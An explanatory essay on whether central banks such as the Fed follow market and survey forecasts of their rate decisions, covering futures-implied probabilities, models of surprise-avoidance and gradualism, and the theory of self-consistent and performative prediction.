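# Do central banks and other policymakers follow the forecasts made of their decisions?

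## How do markets forecast a rate decision, and what would it mean for the forecast to cause it?

Central banks set short-term interest rates, and many people try to predict their decisions. Traders buy contracts that pay out according to the next decision, economists answer surveys about it, and members of the public bet on it online. Central bankers see many of these forecasts before they vote, so their decision may depend partly on what people expected. Forecasters may then be right partly because their forecasts influenced the decision. This possibility matters for monetary policy and for anyone who scores forecasters on rate decisions, including developers who train AI systems on questions with known answers.

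The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. In the United States, it is a target range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend reserves to one another overnight. Most changes are 25 basis points, or 0.25 percentage points. Brookings' *What is a 'reaction function' in central banking?* explains that mortgage and corporate borrowing rates depend partly on what markets expect the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to do later. Changes in those expectations can therefore move borrowing rates before the Fed votes.

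The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which consists of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents, votes on the rate. It has eight rate-setting meetings in 2026, and its chair, Kevin Warsh, plans seven in 2027 and six in 2028, according to Gerlach's *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* (2026). A meeting usually lasts two days. Staff brief the members on markets and the economy, the members discuss and vote, and the Committee publishes a short statement with the new range. On September 16, 2026, all twelve members voted to raise the range by 25 basis points to 3.75–4%, the first rise since July 2023, as Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) reported. Six weeks later the Committee held it there by ten votes to two. Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack dissented because they wanted another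 quarter-point rise, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase* (2026).

### The forecasts that policymakers see

The September meeting opened with a briefing from the manager of the Fed's market operations, who told the Committee that investors put high odds on a 25-basis-point rise at that meeting. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), this was based on market prices and "market outreach", meaning conversations with investors. The manager also reported survey results about the rest of the year. Such briefings are routine. Crane Data (2026), a news service on money-market funds, quotes earlier minutes in which the manager reported that investors and survey respondents then expected no change.

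The best-known prices are those of fed funds futures, contracts whose value depends on the average federal funds rate in a given month. CME Group, which runs the exchange, converts these prices into probabilities for each coming meeting on its *FedWatch* web page, which journalists quote widely. The Atlanta Fed's daily *Market Probability Tracker* uses options on a related overnight rate. A set of options gives probabilities for a range of possible rates, while a futures price gives only an average. But these options cover three-month periods, so they do not isolate a single meeting.

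The survey is the New York Fed's *Survey of Market Expectations* (2026), which the bank's trading desk sends to dealers, asset managers and hedge funds to help policymakers understand what markets expect. FOMC members play no part in its design. In July 2026, 63 of the 65 firms replied, and on average they gave an 87% chance to no change at that month's meeting. For the rate after the September meeting, they gave a 61% chance to the existing range and 29% to the range the Committee chose. Investors changed their minds considerably in the eight weeks between the survey and the September meeting.

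Private firms and news organisations run polls too. The *MPP shadow policy survey* (2026), run by the economic consultancy MacroPolicy Perspectives, aims to collect the consensus expectations "that the FOMC uses as an input into its policy decisions". This is an outsider's view of how the Committee works, though the briefings make it an understandable one. Polls and prices are not independent of each other. The results of a CNBC survey from before Warsh took office, excerpted in Metals Mine's *Fed is likely to lower rates only two more times*, mirrored futures pricing.

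Prediction markets are the easiest to read. Traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated outcome happens, so a price of 95 cents on the dollar corresponds to a 95% chance. In late November 2026 the prediction market Polymarket showed a 95% chance of a December rate rise, on turnover above $60 million, according to EconoTimes' *December Fed Hike Contract Reaches 95% Implied Probability* (2026). The manager's September account of rate expectations mentions no prediction market, but any member can look up the odds.

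### From a futures price to a probability

A market-implied probability is the chance of a decision, calculated from the prices of contracts whose payouts depend on that decision. A fed funds futures contract settles at 100 minus the month's average effective federal funds rate, the rate banks actually paid. Most meetings fall partway through a month, so calculating a probability from the contract's price takes some arithmetic.

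Take a 30-day month in which the old rate of 3.63% applies for 16 days and the new rate, whatever it turns out to be, for 14. September 2026 had this calendar; the price here is hypothetical. Suppose the contract trades at 96.30 before the meeting. The implied average is 100 − 96.30 = 3.70%, and the unknown rate *r* after the meeting has to satisfy

(16 × 3.63 + 14 × *r*) / 30 = 3.70

which gives *r* = (111.00 − 58.08) / 14 = 3.78%. Traders on average expect a rise of 15 basis points. If the only possibilities are no change and a rise of 25, the chance of a rise is 15/25, or 60%.

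The same numbers define the policy surprise, which is the gap between the decision and what market prices implied just before it. A rise of 25 basis points would be a surprise of +10, and no change would be a surprise of −15. Either choice would surprise somebody, because neither matches the 15-point rise that prices implied.

CME Group's FedWatch method assumes that the Fed moves only in multiples of 25 basis points and that the effective rate moves in proportion to the target. It also needs a known starting rate and no second change within the month, and it allows for only two neighbouring outcomes. In CME Group's worked example, the September 2022 meeting, futures implied a rise of 72.5 basis points, or 2.9 steps of 25. The method converts this into a 90% chance of three steps and a 10% chance of two, with no probability assigned to one step or four.

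That restriction can mislead. EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, contract prices implied a 94.6% chance of a quarter-point rise at the coming meeting and a 5.4% chance of a half-point rise. The average expected rise was therefore 26.35 basis points, and the FedWatch method assigns all the probability to those two outcomes whenever the average is between 25 and 50. But a trader who saw a 3% chance of no change, an 88.6% chance of a quarter-point rise and an 8.4% chance of a half-point rise would expect the same average rise. If the reported figures were calculated from futures in this way, they do not show that investors had ruled out a hold.

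Economists have worried most about the assumption that the price contains no risk premium. A firm that would lose money if rates rose may sell futures as insurance and accept a slightly lower price than its own forecast implies. The futures rate is then higher than the rate traders expect, and the calculation magnifies the error because it attributes the whole month's premium to the days after the meeting. In the example, a premium of one basis point means that traders expect an average of 3.69%. Removing the premium lowers the implied rate after the meeting to about 3.76% and the chance of a rise from 60% to 51%.

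The error from a premium grows much larger late in the month. Kuttner (2000), in *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates*, calculated that with two days remaining, a one-basis-point premium becomes an error of 15 basis points, or 60 percentage points of probability on a quarter-point move. For changes in the last three days of a month, Kuttner used the next month's contract. Surprises are easier to measure than probabilities because Kuttner could compare the futures rate on the day of the decision with the rate the day before, which cancels out any premium that stays steady overnight. In the example, a rate rise would lift the futures rate from 3.70% to about 3.747%. Multiplying that increase by 30/14 gives the surprise of 10 basis points.

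### Three reasons for forecast and decision to agree

Between July and September 2026, the expected decision changed from a probable hold to a probable rise, and the Committee then raised the rate. This could have happened in three different ways.

Investors and the Committee may have followed the same data. A central bank's reaction function is the way its decisions depend on economic conditions, and anyone who knows it and reads the statistics can predict a decision without influencing it. Fed staff estimated in September that inflation had edged up to 3.8%, and unemployment had come down to 4.1%. Traders could see the public reports behind both numbers. At the October press conference, Warsh discussed GDP growth, business investment, payrolls and unemployment claims, which are also public, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*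 (2026). Forecasters study the reaction function explicitly. MacroPolicy Perspectives, for example, asked its respondents for the highest August inflation reading at which the Fed would still leave rates unchanged in September.

Or the Committee may have told investors what it was going to do. This is the purpose of forward guidance, a central bank's public statements about its likely future decisions. The dot plot, the Fed's quarterly chart of its officials' individual projections for the policy rate, can have the same effect. *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?*, a Fed staff report, examines how far investors adjust to it. When guidance works, the intended decision causes the forecast. Warsh dislikes the practice and, according to Brookings, complained at a press conference that market prices end up "reflecting back what we've said". In June 2026 the Committee removed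 the forward-looking language from its statement, but it can also influence expectations without formal guidance. The Federal Reserve minutes attribute the shift in expectations before the September meeting partly to FOMC communications and partly to inflation data, which is official support for both explanations.

The remaining possibility is that the Committee moved toward what investors expected. Some members might have preferred to wait, but voted for a rise because investors already expected one and a hold would have unsettled markets. The forecast is a cause of the decision only in this case. The manager's explanation in the minutes cannot confirm or exclude this possibility, because it covers why investors changed their minds, not why members voted as they did.

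To separate this last case from the others, we can ask whether the vote would have differed if the market's number had been different and the economy the same. In the futures example, a large fund might have to buy contracts quickly for reasons of its own, pushing the price from 96.30 to 96.37. The implied average would then be 3.63% and the implied chance of a rise zero, but inflation and employment would not have changed. Members who were following the data or had already announced a plan would vote as they would have anyway, and traders who believed the new price would lose money. If the new price instead led members to hold rates when they would otherwise have raised them, the forecast would be a cause of the decision.

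The test covers any way a forecast could cause a decision, not just through a dislike of surprises. If members changed their votes because they took the new price as evidence about the economy, the forecast would still be a cause. Warsh has called market prices "probably the most important source of information to guide central bankers", and a chair who believes that has a reason to respond to a price even without wanting to please traders.

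A forecast can also make the decision it predicts less likely. Treasury yields rose by around 35 basis points in the weeks before the September meeting, partly because investors expected higher policy rates. Higher yields raise borrowing costs, which slows spending and so weakens the case for a rate rise. This effect on the vote cannot explain why the forecast and the decision agree, which would require the forecast to make the predicted decision more likely.

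The answer can also differ from meeting to meeting. No plausible futures price would have stopped a rate rise when inflation was far above target and no one was inclined to wait, but the forecast could decide the outcome with only a small influence if half the Committee is close to indifferent. We would expect a long record of decisions that match the market's last forecast under all three explanations, so the match alone does not distinguish between them.

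### How a question on a rate decision resolves

Firms filling in the September form of the New York Fed's *Survey of Market Expectations* (2026) enter the percent chance that the midpoint of the target range will lie in each of ten brackets immediately after the meeting. The brackets run from 2.50% or less to 4.51% or more, and the entries must add up to 100. A range of 3.75–4% has a midpoint of 3.875%, so it belongs in the bracket from 3.76% to 4.00%. The same form has a grid of nine scenarios for unemployment and inflation, and firms enter the policy rate they would expect at the end of the year in each one. These answers describe the reaction function as investors see it, separately from their forecast of the economy.

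Forecasting platforms and prediction markets more often use a yes-or-no question or a short list of outcomes. A typical question would be "Will the FOMC raise the target range for the federal funds rate at its meeting of December 8–9, 2026?" The rules would name the Committee's official statement as the source and cover unusual cases, such as a change between meetings, which the Fed made in October 1998. Small differences in wording can change the answer. If the FOMC raised the range by 50 basis points, the answer to this question would be yes, but the answer to "Will the FOMC raise the range by 25 basis points?" would be no.

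Once the statement is out, resolving a question about the rate decision takes little judgment. Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) shows that the statement for the October 2026 meeting began with the words "The Committee decided to maintain the target range", so a question about an October rise resolved as no, even though two members voted for one. A forecaster who had given the rise a 10% chance would get the same score whether the other ten members had followed the data, kept to a plan or deferred to the futures market. The same is true of the reward for an AI system trained on the resolved question.

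## Why would a central bank avoid surprising markets?

One reason policymakers might care about forecasts of their votes is that surprises do damage. Banks and funds choose their investments partly based on the policy rate they expect, so an unexpected decision changes the value of their holdings. An institution that has borrowed heavily to invest may then have to sell assets quickly or cut its lending, which hurts the wider economy. A central bank that worries about this may set a rate slightly closer to what investors expect than the one it thinks best.

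### A compromise between two rates

Let ω be the rate the economy needs, meaning the policy rate that would best stabilise inflation and employment, and let x be the rate the market expects. The bank chooses its rate r to make this loss as small as possible:

(1 − α)(r − ω)² + α(r − x)²

The surprise weight α lies between 0 and 1. It measures how much the bank cares about matching expectations rather than giving the economy the rate it needs. Both gaps are squared, so a gap of 20 basis points costs four times as much as a gap of 10. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to r is zero:

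2(1 − α)(r − ω) + 2α(r − x) = 0

which gives r = (1 − α)ω + αx. The bank sets a weighted average of the rate the economy needs and the rate the market expects.

Suppose the right interest rate for the economy is 4.00%, the market expects 3.80% and α is 0.25. The bank sets 0.75 × 4.00 + 0.25 × 3.80 = 3.95%. With gaps measured in basis points, its loss is 0.75 × 5² + 0.25 × 15² = 75, compared with 0.25 × 20² = 100 if it set 4.00%. Because the gaps are squared, stopping 5 basis points short adds only 18.75 to the loss, while reducing the surprise from 20 to 15 basis points subtracts 43.75.

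Investors who understand the bank's rule will use it when they forecast, which limits what x can be. If E is their average expectation, their forecast must satisfy x = E[r] = (1 − α)E[ω] + αx. As long as α is below 1, this simplifies to x = E[ω]. Investors forecast the rate the economy will need, and the bank's decisions are right on average, so its concern for the market does not push rates up or down over the years.

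Avoiding surprises does change how the bank responds to late news. If the economy turns out to need a rate n higher than investors expected, the bank sets E[ω] + (1 − α)n. In the example, investors expected 3.80%, and an inflation report on the eve of the meeting raised the rate the economy needs by 20 basis points. The bank set 3.95%, only 15 basis points above the forecast. Had the same report come out a month earlier, investors would have raised their forecast to 4.00% and the bank would have set that rate.

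Suppose x moves by δ for no good reason, as when the large fund's purchases pushed the implied rate from 3.78% down to 3.63%. The decision then moves by αδ, which here is a little under 4 basis points. The surprise weight α is therefore the causal effect on the decision of each basis point of change in the forecast. Because decisions come in steps of 25 basis points, a shift of 4 would matter only in a close vote. The distorted price would have missed the decision by 15 basis points on average if the bank had ignored it, but it misses by about 11 because the bank moved toward it. Traders who bet against the distortion earn correspondingly less.

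### How general is the result?

The averaging rule depends on squared costs, but the underreaction to late news does not. *Kites and Quails* (Bonomi and Uppal, 2024) proves that the underreaction occurs for a much wider class of central banks. In its model, the bank learns part of what the economy will need and makes a public statement. Investors then choose their positions, more news arrives, and the bank sets the rate. This sequence imitates the roughly six weeks between Fed meetings. Those weeks end with a "blackout period" when officials do not speak publicly about policy, so the Fed cannot prepare investors for its response to news that arrives then.

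In this version x is the average position that investors have taken, expressed as the policy rate at which it would perform best. The cost of surprise can be any increasing function g of the average squared gap between positions and the decision, provided that extra surprise never becomes cheaper as surprises grow. With g′ and g″ for the first and second derivatives of g, the bank's response to one unit of late news is

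(1 − α) / ((1 − α) + α[g′ + 2g″(r − x)²])

The numerator is positive and the denominator is larger, so the response always lies between 0 and 1. If g is the squared gap, then g′ = 1 and g″ = 0, and the response is 1 − α as before. If large surprises are disproportionately harmful, g″ is positive and the bank responds less fully to large news than to small news.

Bonomi and Uppal find that underreacting is the bank's best available policy if surprises do hurt the economy and no investor is big enough to influence the decision. The second condition matters because large institutions could exploit the bank's caution. The bank should also say everything it knows before investors choose their positions, because it can act fully on whatever it has explained by then.

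Bonomi and Uppal's example from practice is March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed over a weekend. On the Friday, futures implied a 60% chance that the Fed would raise rates by 25 basis points at its coming meeting and a 40% chance that it would raise them by 50. Within days, the implied chance of a 50-point rise had fallen to zero, and the chance of no rise was more than a third. The Fed raised rates by 25 basis points. According to the minutes, some participants would have considered 50 appropriate if the banks had not been in trouble. Bonomi and Uppal also applied a Taylor rule, a formula that computes a policy rate from inflation and the strength of output. It gave 6.17% for the second quarter of 2023, while the actual rate was 4.83%.

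The minutes are good evidence that trouble at the banks held the rate down, but weak evidence that the central bank wanted to avoid surprising markets. Bank failures reduce lending and slow the economy, which then needs a lower rate, so a central bank that didn't care about surprises (α = 0) might also have chosen the smaller rise. The market's expectation fell over the same few days, so we can't tell from this one episode whether the central bank was responding to the expectation or to the bank failures. Bonomi and Uppal acknowledge that the Taylor rule predicts actual rates poorly and that rigorous evidence would require a systematic study.

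### Small moves and the bond market

Central banks seldom move to their preferred rate in one step. In *Gradualism*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor, Bernanke (2004) described how the Fed cut rates 24 times between June 1989 and September 1992, by a total of 675 basis points. Twenty-one of those cuts were 25 basis points each. Bernanke contrasted this habit, known as gradualism, with a "cold turkey" strategy of going straight to the rate the Fed's policy committee thinks it will end up with.

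The surprise-weight model cannot easily produce such a long series, because under it the bank has no reason to hold back at the next meeting once investors have absorbed a piece of news. In *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy*, Stein and Sunderam (2018) offered an explanation in which the bank tries to hide how much its plans have changed. Stein was a Fed governor from 2012 to 2014.

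One explanation assumes that the central bank knows something about its intended long-run rate that investors do not, and that it dislikes sharp movements in long-term interest rates. The first assumption would explain why markets react to the bank's announcements at all. The reason for the second may be that sharp movements can damage heavily indebted financial firms. Suppose the bank privately concludes that its policy rate should eventually be 100 basis points higher. If it raises the rate by 100 basis points at once, long-term rates will jump by about as much. So it is tempted to raise the rate by perhaps 25 basis points, hoping investors will think its plans have changed only a little.

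Investors who understand that the bank is tempted to raise rates gradually will see a rise of 25 basis points as the first of several, and long-term rates will go up by more than 25 basis points. Moving cautiously therefore limits the market reaction less than the bank hoped, and it leaves the policy rate below the level the bank thinks is right.

For example, suppose a central bank wants to raise its policy rate by 100 basis points, or one percentage point. Its loss is the squared distance between its rate and its target, plus θ times the squared change in long-term rates, where θ measures how much the bank dislikes bond-market movement. Assume also that θ is 0.16, and that investors can see the policy rate exactly and infer the bank's target from it.

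| Share of any change that investors expect the bank to make at once | Actual rise (basis points) | Change in plans that investors infer (basis points) | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 100 | 125 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 86 | 86 | 0.14 |

If the bank's target for its rate rises by 100 and investors expect it to make 80% of any change at once, its best choice is a rise of 80. A rise of 100 would make investors infer a change of 125, and long-term rates would overshoot. But investors correctly infer a change of 100 from the rise of 80, so long-term rates move by the full 100 and the bank has missed its target without any benefit. It would be better off if investors knew that it always made the full change at once. It cannot keep to that policy, however, because it would be tempted to raise its rate by only 86, which investors would mistake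 for the full change. Investors would notice and expect partial moves again, and the bank would end up back at 80.

This is a commitment problem, and Stein and Sunderam suggest solving it by appointing an official who cares less about the bond market than society does. Such an official is less tempted to adjust the decision to limit market movement, and investors who know this do not read hidden plans into each move. When investors can infer everything, as in the table, the best official does not care about bond-market movement at all.

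Real decisions are harder to read, partly because the Fed rounds its rate changes to multiples of 25 basis points, so small moves can hide some information. In one version of their model, Stein and Sunderam set θ, the weight the bank puts on avoiding market volatility, to 1 and made the variance of this noise one-tenth of the variance of the bank's changes in target. The bank then moves rates by only 29 basis points when it wants to move them by 100. Appointing the best official, whose θ is 0.13 rather than zero, reduces the expected loss by 7%. Stein and Sunderam think it better to change the institution's habits slowly, because investors used to small steps would react badly to an abrupt large one.

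The same reasoning applies to statements. Central Banking's *Jeremy Stein casts doubt on Fed's communication strategy* reports that Stein, who was about to leave the Fed, warned that attempts to manage market volatility through forward guidance might be self-defeating. Ten years earlier, Bernanke had argued that small steps do not necessarily protect bondholders, because a small rise can move long-term rates a good deal if investors take it as the start of a series. He thought a committee that wants a calm bond market should concentrate on making its decisions easy to forecast, by explaining its outlook and following a regular strategy. That would narrow the gap between r and x by moving x rather than r.

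### When expectations change the decision

Stein and Sunderam's account of small steps depends on what investors infer from a decision, not on their forecast causing it. But the same two assumptions can also make the forecast a cause. Stein and Sunderam imagine a committee deciding whether to "taper", or start reducing its monthly bond purchases. A report on new jobs is due just before the meeting. Everyone knows that one month's figure contains little information, but investors get the idea that the committee will taper only if the economy has added more than 200,000 jobs. The figure is 160,000.

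Investors now think a taper is unlikely. If the committee tapered anyway, they would infer that its private view was much tougher than they had supposed, and bond yields would jump. A committee that wants to avoid the jump may wait, even if it sees no real difference between 160,000 and 200,000, and waiting would make the investors' arbitrary idea at least partly right.

An example shows how investors' beliefs can push a committee toward delay. Suppose the committee's private view is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to +1, and that without the bond market it would taper whenever the view is above 0. If investors know this, a taper moves their estimate of the view from 0 to +0.5 and a delay moves it to −0.5. The two choices disturb the market equally, so the committee can follow its own judgment. If investors instead believe that the committee would taper only if its view were above 0.5,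 a taper moves their estimate to +0.75 and a delay moves it to only −0.25. Delay now disturbs the market less, although the economy has not changed. Stein and Sunderam present this as a sketch. They claim that a shift in investors' beliefs pushes the committee's real threshold in the same direction, but not necessarily by the same amount.

In their main model, the bank is just as cautious in responding to public news. When a high inflation figure pushes up long-term rates, the bank can limit the rise by raising its own rate less than the figure warrants, as if it had private reasons to be less concerned. It is tempted to do this as long as investors think it knows anything they don't. In the version where investors can read its decisions exactly, the bank responds as slowly to public inflation figures as to its own private conclusions, however little of the information is private.

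### Evidence from the Fed's own meetings

Fed officials have expressed concern about unsettling markets. At the March 1994 meeting Alan Greenspan, then chair, thought the policy rate would eventually have to reach 4 to 4½%, but argued that a 50-basis-point increase would create "far more instability than we realize". In August 2004 he described the ideal move as one to which "the markets respond with a shrug".

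To see whether such concerns had grown, Stein and Sunderam searched all 216 FOMC transcripts from 1985 to 2011 for six terms: "financial market", "equity market", "bond market", "credit market", "fixed income" and "volatility". They divided each year's count by the total number of words spoken. The frequency rises about fourfold along a linear trend, which accounts for almost 52% of the variation. The trend fits nearly as well if the data end in 2006, so the financial crisis did not create it.

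The count is crude, as they acknowledge, because it treats all remarks about markets alike and does not connect any of them to a vote. A member who mentions volatility may be worried about it or may be telling colleagues to ignore it. Members also discuss markets because prices contain information about the economy, or because mortgage and bond rates affect spending, and neither reason requires a dislike of surprises.

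Stein and Sunderam also derived a prediction that could disprove their explanation. Long-term rates include a term premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. A central bank that dislikes bond-market movement should lower its policy rate when the premium jumps, to offset part of the resulting rise in long-term rates. If the Fed has become more gradual because it cares more about the bond market, it should also have begun to respond more strongly to the premium.

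Stein and Sunderam's model accounts moderately well for how slowly the Fed moves rates. Economists who fit the Fed's rate to quarterly data typically find a weight of about 0.85 on the previous quarter's rate and 0.15 on the rate that current conditions call for. The model's simulated data also give 0.85 when the central bank has a modest dislike of bond-market movement. But actual rate changes have a correlation of about 0.30 with the change one quarter earlier and with the change two quarters earlier, while in that simulation the correlations are 0.12 and roughly zero. The fit improves only if the bank dislikes bond-market movement much more and most of its news is private. Stein and Sunderam do not claim to explain all of the Fed's gradualism.

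### When the market disagrees with the bank

A central bank might have to take account of market opinion even if it did not mind surprising investors. Caballero and Simsek (2022), in *Monetary Policy with Opinionated Markets*, start from the fact that investors often think the Fed is wrong about the economy. In their model, the bank and investors see the same data and know each other's views, but interpret the data differently. The bank wants only to keep output at the level the economy can sustain, and does not mind if markets move.

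Suppose the bank expects strong demand, which would call for a rate of 4%, while the market expects weaker demand, which would call for 3%. Both sides learn from new data, and 60% of any disagreement lasts into the next period. The market therefore expects the bank still to be 0.6 percentage points too optimistic next period, and so to keep rates too high and push output 0.6% below its sustainable level. People who expect a weaker economy next period spend less in this one, and in the model their spending falls by the same 0.6%. Because this already restrains demand, the bank sets a rate of 3.4% rather than 4% to keep output on target.

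In general, the bank sets its rate at (1 − φ) times the rate implied by its own view plus φ times the rate implied by the market's view, where φ is the share of the disagreement that persists. This has the same form as the surprise-weight rule, but the market's view matters for a different reason. In the example, investors know the bank's view and correctly predict 3.4%, so the bank has no surprise to reduce. It departs from the rate implied by its own view because the market's pessimism has already slowed the economy. If new data quickly persuaded investors that the bank was right, φ would be small and the bank could act almost entirely on its own view.

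The market's view passes the causal test too. If investors become more optimistic while the bank's opinion stays the same, the bank raises its rate. But the direction of the effect depends on why investors expect higher rates. If they foresee strong demand, their optimism raises spending now and the bank has to raise its rate. If they think the bank is about to be too strict, spending falls and the bank has less need to raise its rate. The rise in Treasury yields before the September 2026 meeting could therefore have strengthened or weakened the case for a rate rise.

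There is good evidence that these disagreements exist. Caballero and Simsek compared the forecasts of Fed staff with those of private forecasters from 1990 to 2013. When the staff expected a higher policy rate than the private forecasters did, they usually expected higher inflation too, and the differences often lasted for many quarters. These data support the model's assumptions but do not show that the Fed moved policy towards investors' views. Caballero and Simsek describe at least one occasion when it did not move far enough to satisfy them. In December 2007 the Fed cut its rate by 25 basis points when investors wanted a larger cut. Share prices fell, and a Morgan Stanley economist told the press of a growing sense that "the Fed doesn't get it".

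Investors can also misread a decision. When the bank raises rates in response to temporary strength in the economy, they may think it is starting a long series of increases, and long-term rates then rise too far. Caballero and Simsek call this a tantrum shock. A bank that fears one will move more cautiously still, and it has a reason to explain its decisions even to investors whose minds it cannot change.

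Market prices can affect the policy rate even when they don't reflect investors' opinions about the outlook. In Caballero and Simsek (2026), *Forward Guidance and Financial Conditions*, the economy responds to share prices, long-term yields and exchange rates, which investors sometimes move for unrelated reasons. They cite their earlier work, in which money flowing into the stock market for such reasons raised share prices, then output and inflationary pressure, and, after a long delay, the Fed's policy rate. In their 2022 model, the central bank could adjust its rate freely and cancel any unwanted effect of market opinion on output. In the 2026 model, it adjusts the rate gradually, so some of the effect remains.

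### Other reasons to move slowly

Most explanations of gradualism don't depend on what markets expect. The best known comes from the economist William Brainard, who in 1967 studied policymakers unsure how strongly their actions work. Suppose a bank wants to reduce inflation by one percentage point, and each one-point rise in the policy rate reduces it by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, with equal chances. A one-point rise misses the target by half a point either way, for an average squared miss of 0.25. A rise of 0.8 points reduces inflation by 0.4 or 1.2 points, and the average squared miss falls to 0.20, the lowest the bank can achieve. The bank goes 80% of the way, like the bank in the bond-market example, even though it doesn't take bondholders into account.

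Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty does not always call for caution. If doing too little would be especially harmful, the bank should do more than it otherwise would. He thought this helped to explain why the Fed cut rates relatively fast from 2001, when inflation was falling and there was a risk that prices would start to fall too. But there are other reasons for small steps. Early economic data are often inaccurate, so a bank that reacts strongly may be reacting to an error. Small steps also let officials watch the effects before deciding how much further to go, and they give commercial banks time to adjust to changes in their short-term funding costs.

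The economist Michael Woodford proposed that moving in a series of small steps gives the Fed more influence over long-term rates. If the Fed has a reputation for doing this, a small rise leads investors to expect more, and long-term rates go up at once. The Fed can then influence mortgages and corporate borrowing without large swings in its own rate. Woodford's bank therefore wants investors to react strongly to a small move, which is the reaction Stein and Sunderam's bank hoped to avoid.

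Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, doubted that there was much gradualism to explain. The economy changes slowly, so a bank that responded fully at every meeting would still change rates gradually. His evidence was that long-term rates respond less to changes in the policy rate than they would if investors expected each change to be the first of several. Caballero and Simsek offer a possible answer, which is that investors who disagree with the bank do not expect further changes even when the bank does. Bernanke cited studies, published after Rudebusch's, which found that both a slow-moving economy and deliberate gradualism were necessary to explain the record of rate changes. He declined to give a definitive verdict on the reasons for deliberate gradualism, according to the excerpt that USINFO (2004) published.

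A long series of small rate changes is therefore poor evidence that a central bank follows the market. It would also make forecasters look accurate whatever caused it, because a bank that raised its rate by 25 basis points at its last meeting is fairly easy to predict at the next.

The timing of news should help distinguish the explanations. A bank that is cautious only because it is unsure how its decisions affect the economy will respond the same way to an inflation report whether it arrives a month or a day before the meeting. A bank with a surprise weight of 0.25 will respond fully to the early report but make only three-quarters of that response to the late one. If the futures price moved by 20 basis points for no economic reason, and without affecting anyone's spending, the first bank would ignore the move and the second would change its rate by 5 basis points.

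## Can two opposite forecasts of the same decision both come true?

If a central bank moves toward the market's forecast, forecasters have to allow for the effect of the forecast itself. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made economic forecasting impossible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the modern research, he thought any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

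Grunberg and Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about election polls, which can draw voters toward the leader or toward the underdog. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but loses half a point for every point above 50% that a published poll gives her. If a pollster published 60%, she would get only 55%. If the pollster published 56.7% instead, she would lose about 3.3 points and the forecast would be correct. A forecast that is still correct after people react to it is called self-consistent.

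### When does a self-consistent forecast exist?

Let p be the published chance of some event, and R(p) the actual chance once people have reacted to p. The forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p. A chance can't be below 0 or above 1, so R(p) − p is zero or positive when p is 0, and zero or negative when p is 1. If R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. At least one self-consistent forecast therefore exists, whether people tend to fulfil forecasts or to defeat them.

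The proof does not identify the number to publish. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to work it out in advance, a forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters half-believed the poll, the correct number would be different. But forecasters can also learn from experience. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that some learning methods arrive at accurate forecasts using only past forecasts and outcomes, without knowing how people react. The upper bound on their error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. A committee that meets eight times a year provides observations slowly, and people may not react the same way throughout.

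Some critics thought Simon had proved less than he claimed. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that his proof rests mainly on a claim about society rather than mathematics. This seems right, since we can learn whether R is continuous only from facts about people. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied the more complicated case of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

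An objection with more bearing on interest rates is that policy choices are discrete. A committee either raises the rate by 25 basis points or leaves it alone. Barrow (1998), in *In short*, a letter about Simon's proof, insisted that the theorem behind it "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The objection is fair against a forecast that says only yes or no, but weaker against a probability. If investors are unsure what the committee thinks the economy needs, the chance of a rise increases smoothly with the market's forecast, even though the decision itself is all-or-nothing.

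Without that uncertainty, the number of correct forecasts depends on the direction of the jump. If the committee is certain to raise when the market gives a rise more than a 50% chance, and certain to hold otherwise, forecasts of 0% and 100% are both correct. Now suppose high expectations push up bond yields and slow the economy so much that the committee instead holds whenever the market's forecast is 50% or more and raises whenever it is lower. Then no forecast is correct. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a case with this structure, in which a forecaster who always adjusts to the last outcome alternates between 0% and 100% forever.

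### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning, where the standard theory had assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as a forecast can when people publish it or act on it. In their framework, the distribution of outcomes depends on which forecasting model people use.

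A model can then be good in two senses. It is performatively stable if no other model would have better predicted the outcomes that occurred while the first was in use. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error when each model is judged on the outcomes its own use would cause.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus one-fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the chance of heads exactly 75%. Its expected squared error, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, is 0.188. A forecast of 83% is too high, because it makes the chance of heads only 77%, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183. Exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more predictable, and up to a point this reduces the expected error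 by more than the exaggeration adds.

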